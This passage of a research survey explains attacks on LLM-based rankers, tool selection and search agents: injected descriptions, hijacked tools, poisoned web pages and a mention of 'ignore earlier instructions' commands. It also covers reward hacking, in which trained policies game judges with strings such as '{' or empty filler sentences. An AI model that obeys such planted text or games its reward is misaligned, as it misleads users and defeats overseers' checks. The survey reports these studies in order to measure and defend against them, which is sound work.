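| LLM Guidance | 0.146 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| StealthRank | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.115 |

The same methods tended to work best on all four language models. Between any two models, the rank correlation of the methods' gains was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The size of the gains varied much more, and GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence. All four models date from 2024, so the similarity in order may not extend to current rankers.

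The cross-encoder's correlations with the language models were only 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations to a product's text lowered its rank with the cross-encoder but raised it with every language model. The cross-encoder gave the largest gain to LLM Guidance, whose summary repeats the product type and so matches the query more closely. StealthRank's strings may have benefited similarly because they tend to repeat product words.

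The disagreement between the cross-encoder and the language models shows only that the two kinds of ranker respond to different features of a text. It doesn't show that quotations only exploit the language models' errors, because the cross-encoder is a single model with weaknesses of its own. For example, it rewards repeating the word "blender", which doesn't make a blender more suitable.

### What remains after filtering

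A platform could screen descriptions before ranking them. Nimase and colleagues tried a keyword filter with 78 promotional words and phrases, and a detector based on Qwen2.5-14B. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions, the same share as the keyword filter. When either one flagged an edit, they restored the original text, so the gain was zero.

| Method | No filter | Detector | Keyword filter | Both filters |
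|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
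| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

The detector removed all of the gradient attacks' gains. A perplexity filter would also help against these attacks, because their strings made descriptions 1.6 to 9 times as hard to predict. The filter would do nothing against TAP or the six best rewrites, whose texts were on average more predictable than the originals.

The two filters caught different methods. The keyword filter flagged 74% of the Content Improvement rewrites but only 19% of those with added statistics, while the detector flagged 31% and 74%, respectively. Using both helped but also flagged 10% of unedited descriptions. Even with both filters, TAP with Qwen as the writing model kept nearly half its gain.

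The detector flagged 60% of TAP's additions when Llama wrote them and only 22% when Qwen did. The Qwen writer was the same model as the detector, which may make its texts look less suspicious, though the researchers didn't test this. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The threshold is also hard to set. When the researchers chose it on four datasets to flag 5% of clean texts, it flagged 43% of the clean texts in the fifth.

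### The same texts under another script

The measured gain can depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. Nimase and colleagues scored the texts from StealthRank's published program twice, using the same ranker weights. The average gain was 0.25 with the program's own evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared procedure.

StealthRank's own script wraps the prompt in the chat format of an older model, Llama 2, and words the query and lists the products differently from the shared procedure. The shared procedure also takes the median over ten shuffles. The researchers didn't vary these factors one at a time, so nobody knows which caused the drop.

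StealthRank would have looked stronger than TAP if scored with its own script. The original figure may still be accurate for a platform that uses exactly the format the attacker optimized for. But readers can't adjust published results by dividing them by five, because the drop varies by dataset. The gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03 on one dataset and only from 0.05 to 0.04 on another.

Success rates from papers that used different scripts can't show which attack is strongest. JudgeDeceiver's 90% in one study and 23% in another may reflect the set-ups as much as the method. CORE, a 2026 ranking optimizer from the University of Illinois, is also hard to compare with other attacks. Its developers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which are more capable rankers than those in GEO-BENCH, but they used their own benchmark and success measure. Comparisons within one study are more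 reliable, as long as every method is tested with the same prompt and the same shuffles. Results from live platforms are even less settled. PPC Land reports that Martinez's survey found no technique with a stable effect across platforms on whether people find or visit a page.

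## Tools and web pages that must be retrieved before they are chosen

An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description before each step because the text would overflow its prompt. Long lists also cause mistakes. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) found that an agent picked the right tool 81.7% of the time from a list of 10 and 62.5% from a list of 40.

Large systems therefore work in two stages. A *retriever* reduces the catalog to a few candidates, often five, and the language model then chooses among them. Similarly, in AI search, a search engine returns perhaps ten web pages, and the model writes its answer from them.

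Tool retrievers usually compare meanings. An *embedding model* turns the request q and each description d into lists of numbers, f(q) and f(d), and gives texts about similar things similar lists. The retriever then computes

sim(q, d) = f(q)·f(d) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(d)‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and passes on the k tools with the highest values. A tool's chance of winning is therefore

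P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved).

Retrieval and selection depend on different qualities of the text. A retriever is likely to return a tool described as "Forecasts rain and wind for any city" for the question "Will I need an umbrella in Lyon tomorrow?" because the two are close in meaning. Adding "Always choose this tool" may sway the language model, but it makes the description less similar to the question. The earlier experiments on praise gave the model a fixed list of tools, so they measured only selection.

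### ToolHijacker

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack designed to get a tool both retrieved and chosen. The attacker publishes one tool for one task, such as weather forecasts, and has no access to the agent's model, its retriever, the other tools or the users' requests. The attacker therefore builds a stand-in for each, including five invented requests.

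The tool's description has two parts, R for retrieval and S for selection. In the gradient-free version, a language model reads the five requests and writes R as a general description of a tool that could answer them all. A tree search much like TAP then finds S. It scores each candidate by how many of the five requests the stand-in agent picks the tool for, and stops when a candidate succeeds on all five.

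The gradient-based version starts from the same kind of R and swaps tokens to bring it closer to the five requests. It then optimizes S with a three-part loss like JudgeDeceiver's.

Shi and colleagues added the finished tools to two catalogs, MetaTool (199 ordinary tools) and ToolBench (9,650). They tested seven tasks per catalog, with 100 differently worded requests for each task. An OpenAI embedding model selected five tools for the agent to choose from. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's tool.

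| Agent's model | Gradient-free, MetaTool | Gradient-free, ToolBench | Gradient-based, MetaTool | Gradient-based, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 85% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 78% | 100% | 96% |

The retriever returned the attacker's tool every time from the small catalog and at least 95% of the time from the large one. The researchers tested what each part contributed by removing one part at a time, for a single task with GPT-4o.

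| Description | Version | Retrieved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | Gradient-free | 100% | 99% |
| R only | Gradient-free | 100% | 5% |
| S only | Gradient-free | 65% | 63% |
| R and S | Gradient-based | 100% | 95% |
| R only | Gradient-based | 100% | 0% |
| S only | Gradient-based | 99% | 16% |

In the gradient-free version, R gets the tool retrieved and S gets the agent to choose it. With R alone, the agent always sees the tool but almost never chooses it. When only S is used, the agent chooses the tool nearly every time it is retrieved, but the retriever fails to return it for a third of the requests. In the gradient-based version, the retriever returns the tool even without R, which Shi and colleagues attribute to S absorbing information about the task during optimization. But the agent then rarely chooses the tool, which suggests that this S works only after the text it was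 optimized to follow.

Cruder attacks did much worse. Hand-written commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to output the tool's name, made GPT-4o choose the tool between 0.4% and 32% of the time. JudgeDeceiver succeeded 27% and 28% of the time on the two catalogs. Shi and colleagues attribute the hand-written commands' low rates to the retriever, because an order to ignore instructions doesn't resemble a user's request, such as a question about the weather.

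That is plausible, but this comparison measured only the final choice, so it doesn't separate tools the retriever dropped from tools GPT-4o rejected. Retrieval also doesn't easily explain why the simplest command succeeded 4% of the time with 199 tools but 27% with 9,650, since a larger catalog should make the top five harder to reach. However, the tasks also differed between catalogs.

StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train a model to ignore commands in its data, barely helped. The protected models still chose the attacker's tool 87% to nearly 100% of the time. On MetaTool, a perplexity filter that checks short stretches of text caught one of seven gradient-free descriptions and three of seven gradient-based ones. On ToolBench, it caught no gradient-free descriptions and two gradient-based ones, and it also flagged 3% of the ordinary tools.

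### Spoofing the Toolbox

Shi and colleagues argue that these defenses fail because the descriptions contain no obvious instructions. Dai and colleagues disagree, and their sample of ToolHijacker's output includes the instruction to "always choose THIS tool" and calls it the best option. When they asked a language model to look for malicious descriptions, it flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's in one set of tools and 79% in another, while three dedicated scanners flagged at most 9%.

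Their own attack, TSA, must produce an ordinary-looking description without access to the target agent. It starts from the description of a real tool that the attacker wants to replace. A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes ten versions of this description and adds to eight of them a sentence urging the agent to choose the tool. In each round, a stand-in agent based on Llama 3.3 70B receives a request and a list containing the real tool, the attacker's copy and several other tools.

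The agent can pick the real tool, the copy, an unrelated tool or nothing, and each outcome leads to a different revision. If the agent picks an unrelated tool, for example, the writing model blends the current text with an earlier success. The writing model makes larger changes until a version succeeds, then smaller ones. It also receives examples of past successes and failures, and must bring the text's perplexity below that of the real description.

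With ten tools in the list, the stand-in agent chose the copy in 89% of tests on tools from real MCP servers and 88% of tests on MetaTool. GPT-5, which was not used in the optimization, chose it in 92% and 90%, compared with 81% and 89% for ToolHijacker's descriptions. TSA's advantage over ToolHijacker was larger with most of the other models.

An agent with no preference between a tool and an equally good copy picks the copy about half the time, so these rates should be compared with chance rather than zero. Adding an "important" tag to the real description won 48% and 45% of the tests with the stand-in agent, so the tag may have had no effect. TSA's result is well above chance, especially in a test with three suitable real tools, where the copy won 76% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

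The winning text can be mild. One example calls the tool "a reliable option" and promises precision, which fits the earlier finding that praise that can't be checked affects the choice. Twenty people ranked sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The real descriptions averaged 4.03, TSA's 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. Twenty raters are too few to rule out a small difference between TSA's descriptions and the real ones, but they clearly found ToolHijacker's more suspicious.

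Dai and colleagues gave the agent 10 to 20 tools directly, always including the copy. Their rates therefore measure P(chosen | retrieved), while ToolHijacker's original rates include retrieval. A retriever should also rate a close paraphrase of a real tool's description as similar to the original, so both would probably reach the agent, but the researchers didn't test this. They published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform, and in a simulation with Cline, a real agent program, the agent chose that server every time.

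### Filling every slot

An attacker who controls all the retrieved tools doesn't need to persuade the model. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) publish many tools at once so that no ordinary ones reach the agent.

Their program repeatedly draws a few requests from a list of likely ones and has a language model write descriptions relevant to all of them. It then selects at most B descriptions. If N(q) is the number of selected descriptions within a set distance of request q, the program tries to maximize

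Σ min{k, N(q)},

where the sum runs over all the requests and k is the number of tools the retriever returns. The cap at k keeps it from spending more tools on a request whose slots are already full. With additions amounting to about 1% of the ToolBench catalog, the attack succeeded for up to 95% of requests. Filters that inspect the retrieved tools can't bring back the ones the retriever left out.

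This attack can require hundreds of listings, which a company's vetted catalog would probably not accept. Open registries are easier targets. Jawad and Brunel note that the official MCP Registry, Smithery and similar sites require little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap domain, set no limit on the number of tools, and mostly react to abuse after it happens.

### Live search engines in 2024

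The first experiments on AI search products mostly assumed that the manipulated pages would be retrieved. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news sites on their own domain and hid commands in some of them, for example as tiny white text. Bing Copilot recommended a camera with a hidden command 2.5 times as often as a comparable one without it. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon, the command raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, close to the real cameras' 58%. After the researchers reported the problem, Microsoft said it was adding protections.

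Ordinary searches would not have found these pages, so the researchers told the engines to look on that domain. A smaller test, which included retrieval, used the lab's GitHub page, which already ranked high in searches for the lab. The researchers added a footnote claiming that the page was the only reliable source on the lab's work. Bing Copilot and Perplexity then often failed to cite the lab's main website, although it was the top search result. Few other pages compete in such a search, so this is weak evidence about searches for cameras.

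*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) used TAP to search for hidden commands and kept those that gave the promoted product the best average rank over two responses. The promoted products went from mostly ranking in the bottom half to consistently ranking first.

### What works on newer search models

Language models still respond strongly to text added to a search result, as tests of the CORE optimizer show. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected the top ten Amazon results for each of 3,000 products and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 rank them. The researchers always tried to promote the tenth result, which never reached the top five without added text because the models largely kept Amazon's order. A low position in the search results can therefore hurt a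 product even after it is retrieved.

CORE adds text to a product's listing, checks the new ranking and revises the text. With the best type of text for each model, the tenth-ranked product moved to first place 80% of the time on average. The most effective types were an argument for the desired ranking and the same argument disguised as a customer review.

A seller would have a harder time than Jin and colleagues did. They changed the text after Amazon had returned the results, and their program could test each draft against the list in which the product had to move up. On a real site, the seller doesn't control that list, and the new text could change whether the search returns the product at all.

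*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. It replaced the first one or first three of up to ten real Google results with false pages promoting a product or service. The table shows how often the agent recommended that product or service.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
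|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Claim only in the search preview | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 0% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages | 24.8% | 2.3% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite each other | 37.2% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 65.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product. Hidden commands almost always failed, although in one of the 2024 tests they had worked on Bing at least 95% of the time. False evidence worked much better on most models. Adding different kinds of sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not.

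Moving the planted pages up or down the results made little difference, whereas Amazon's order had a strong effect in the CORE experiment. This may be because the tasks differed: one was to make a recommendation and the other was to produce a ranked list.

The rates are for cases where the attacker has already placed false pages among the top results. Getting three new websites there for a question about health or finance may be much harder than persuading the model. The researchers also ran the models in their own search agent, so the tests don't measure the products that companies sell.

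### Pages that search engines already return

An attacker can avoid that difficulty by adding text to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report from the results. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems that used GPT-4o-mini. Pages that users can write on, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of the retrieved pages. One such page often came up for several questions on the same topic.

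For each topic, the researchers took the user-written page that a system retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search preview to simulate a comment. In one case, they added a single sentence praising an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report called the restaurant highly recommended.

| System | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, all runs | Named it when the page was retrieved |
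|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product, and none named it unless the agent had retrieved the page. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of all reports that cite the planted text, but those figures match the last column, not the results across all runs.

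OmniThink resisted the attack best, probably because it compares passages with each section of the report and keeps only the three closest. This second round of retrieval removed some of the planted text. The attack's success also depended on the topic. For weight-loss supplements, it never reached the agents, because searches rarely returned the same user-written page twice. When the altered page reached the agents, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 30%. STORM named the roadside-assistance service in 100% and the cryptocurrency in none.

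Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant posting false content on the public web. They could only count how often the products cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's product, so Gemini's looks more exposed. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported similar posts and changed their rules. Nobody has measured whether those posts influenced any agent's answers.

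### What an attacker gains after selection

The developer of a malicious tool can gain much more from being chosen than a seller who wins a customer through a recommendation, because the agent sends data to the tool and acts on its replies. Dai and colleagues point out that the agent sees only the message a tool returns. A weather tool could therefore copy files while returning a correct forecast.

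An attacker's tool can collect information through its input fields. *ContextLeak* (2026) optimizes tool descriptions so that the agent chooses the tool and copies private material from its context into the request. The optimizer distinguishes between three outcomes: the agent ignores the tool, chooses it but sends little useful information, or sends it nearly everything the attacker wanted.

A tool's reply can also steer the agent's next step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, include replies written to look like messages from the user, replies that contain a false error message and an instruction to take another action, and replies that direct the agent to a second, harmful tool. Other harm comes from the tool's own code. *MalTool* (2026) used language models to write tools that insert false database entries or download another program. For both behaviors,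 the models needed fewer than three attempts on average to produce a tool that passed an automatic check.

A manipulated search result can cause the same kind of harm if the agent installs the recommended software. Chen and colleagues tested this with add-ons that give agents new skills. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several false sources agreed, even though GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly all the planted product claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 tests with no planted pages.

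## Models trained against a judge or reward model

The attackers described so far all wanted a particular text to win. Reinforcement learning can find winning text without anyone intending it, because training makes the habits that the judge rewards more frequent, and they then earn more reward. This happens whether the habit is better reasoning or a trick that exploits a flaw in the judge. Researchers call gaining reward through such a trick *reward hacking*.

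OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from a real product. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality and rewarded a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets it later checked, this reward tended to favor answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, the habit grew almost as fast in samples without the Nerdy instructions. Model-written text containing goblins also ended up among the examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which showed the same habit.

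### How far a policy can optimize before quality falls

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

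They measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over texts that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under the new policy than under the old one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection,

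R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any change to the policy itself. The number α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

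Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n selection then peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

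The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only make the proxy's scores overstate the improvement. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to the extremal case of Goodhart's law, in which the policy's answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

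The original study found no clean rule for how the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The distance the policy moves should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons, M, raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula fitted the best achievable gold scores well, though with the smallest proxy it did hardly better than plain log M. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

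### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A developer can also stop, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. The 2022 formula predicts the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than one long round would achieve.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, they stayed positive even beyond that divergence if each round had restarted from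 the original policy.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The 2022 prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, which they do when training continues from the latest policy. But it also assumes short rounds, and these policies had already overoptimized before the next round began. A new reward model can correct the scores, but it may not undo a habit the policy has already learned.

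### Predicting which flaw a policy finds first

The scaling laws describe how much quality suffers, but neither they nor tests of the judge alone show which trick the policy will learn. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers was very accurate on ordinary ones, but a policy trained against it learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The researchers had fine-tuned this judge from a less accurate model that often accepted such strings in tests, yet no policy exploited that model.

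*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, explains this with a simple product. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. The *exposure* of a pattern is therefore

N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of answers in which the starting policy produces the pattern, and a the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time appears about five times. If the judge accepts it 61% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step.

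The researchers couldn't test this on an ordinary policy because the model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave one of their 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, with some replaced by these answers. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the shares so that each kind had every share once. This varied how often the policy gave each kind of answer without changing how often a judge accepted it.

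The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones, and the other three each had three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs used policies without planted patterns. A hidden program checked the answers but did not affect the reward. A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers that contained it and fooled the judge rose, as a share of all evaluation answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

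Twelve runs led to exploitation. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest, and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the four main judges. A separation score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure taken before training | Correct first pattern | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
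| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

Acceptance rate alone is nearly as good at showing which patterns are dangerous at all, but much worse at showing which one comes first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help, with a separation of 0.379.

Six further runs gave a stricter comparison, using starting policies with only two planted patterns each. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher acceptance rate or the higher frequency. The pattern with the higher exposure won every time. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

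| Pattern exploited first | Frequency × acceptance | Exposure | Other pattern | Frequency × acceptance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the answer is correct | 2.13% × 61% | 3.33 | A claim that theorems prove it | 0.59% × 90% | 1.35 |
| "{" | 2.46% × 69% | 4.33 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% × 86% | 1.46 |
| A claim that theorems prove it | 1.40% × 90% | 3.23 | A fake system message | 1.87% × 30% | 1.43 |

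Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. The main runs fit log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where t is the training step at which exploitation starts and x is the exposure, so doubling the exposure about halves the time. For an exposure of 3.1, the formula gives step 87. For the run in the table's first row, the predicted step was 82. Exploitation began at step 60, within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

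The result also explains why the accurate judge failed. That judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it came from. When both judged the same starting policies on hard problems, the policies exploited the accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

Blocking one pattern gave limited protection. In four repeated runs, a rule rejected either the pattern that had won before or the one the judge accepted most often, but exploitation still occurred in all four. When the rule blocked the earlier winner, another pattern took over and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly identified the new winning pattern in three of the four runs.

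Exposure predicts only which exploit the policy learns first, because the policy then changes. Once most answers contain that exploit, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, if the policy still produces that pattern. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted patterns.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the strings were planted. In the main runs, they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the policies without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The 12 successes also came from only three starting policies. The results show that, for one small model on mathematics problems, exposure determines which of several available tricks becomes dominant, but not how often an ordinary policy would develop such a trick without planting.

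### Why hard questions matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, writes eight answers to each problem and compares each reward with the average for the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted answer scores 1 − q above the average. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer:

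√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and the advantage is 0.54. An answer that uses a trick to pass on a hard problem may be the only one accepted in its group, in which case training reinforces it more than four times as strongly as one of six accepted answers. In the actual runs, the judge accepted an average of about 20% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, and training reinforced accepted answers about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems.

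How often the judge rejects a pattern also affects whether training reinforces it. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than the average answer on the hard problems but slightly worse on the easy ones, so training on the easy ones should make it rarer. The two sets of problems also differed in their sources, but the pattern's advantage over the average answer still differed between hard and easy problems when the researchers compared problems from a single source.

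### Flaws that nobody planted

Larger policies also exploit judges without any planted strings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it considered satisfied. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same criteria, but their assessments did not affect the reward.

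With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same pattern. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

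A stronger judge can't make up for a poor list of criteria. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that used the criteria preferred the trained policy's answers, while models that judged overall quality without them preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the stronger models as a better reference, but not as ground truth.

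Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a flaw into an ordinary judge by adding a bonus to its score for one feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the total. In six of eight settings the policy learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, probably because it rarely produced the feature, which fits the exposure account. The policy also learned sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Learned self-praise lowered one policy's score on a medical test from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Some of the affected policies lost little on a general chatbot test, perhaps because that test's judge also scores the same features highly.

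All these experiments measure quality with another model, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) computes it exactly. The policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and a program listed every minimal set of facts sufficient for the decision. One flawed judge checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Trained against this judge, the policy learned to cite almost everything. The judge's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the true score was used as the reward instead, it rose to 0.871.

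Random errors in reading the citations weakened the training signal but didn't cause this padding. The survey by Gupta and Joshi likewise finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can halt progress or cause collapse. The damage from the padding varied a lot when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

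In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), replacing a flawed judge with a perfect one at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep learning from stalling. Preventing a complete collapse required the perfect judge at every second step. The policy then kept the pattern that the flawed judge rewarded but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle, this should make it harder to earn reward with an empty answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward.

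One of the reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and its score after the last step served as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had raised it, the researchers had a model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, since the answers were still nearly always wrong.

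The other reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks each step of a solution for mistakes, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned the maximum reward because the sentence contains no mistake, but accuracy fell to zero.

Accuracy is low partly because the problems are difficult, and a model of this size could hardly solve them even before training. The experiment clearly shows that reward can rise without correct answers, but it is weaker evidence of how these reward models would affect a policy that often succeeds.

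Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models directly, using gradients to find tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. For the small Skywork model, 100 tokens raised the average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. For the Qwen model, the score fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The attack had to leave the wrong solution in place, and a wrong step keeps the minimum step score low whatever else the text contains. But a policy trained against the model could stop writing solutions instead, so a reward model that resists a white-box attack may still be unsafe to train against.

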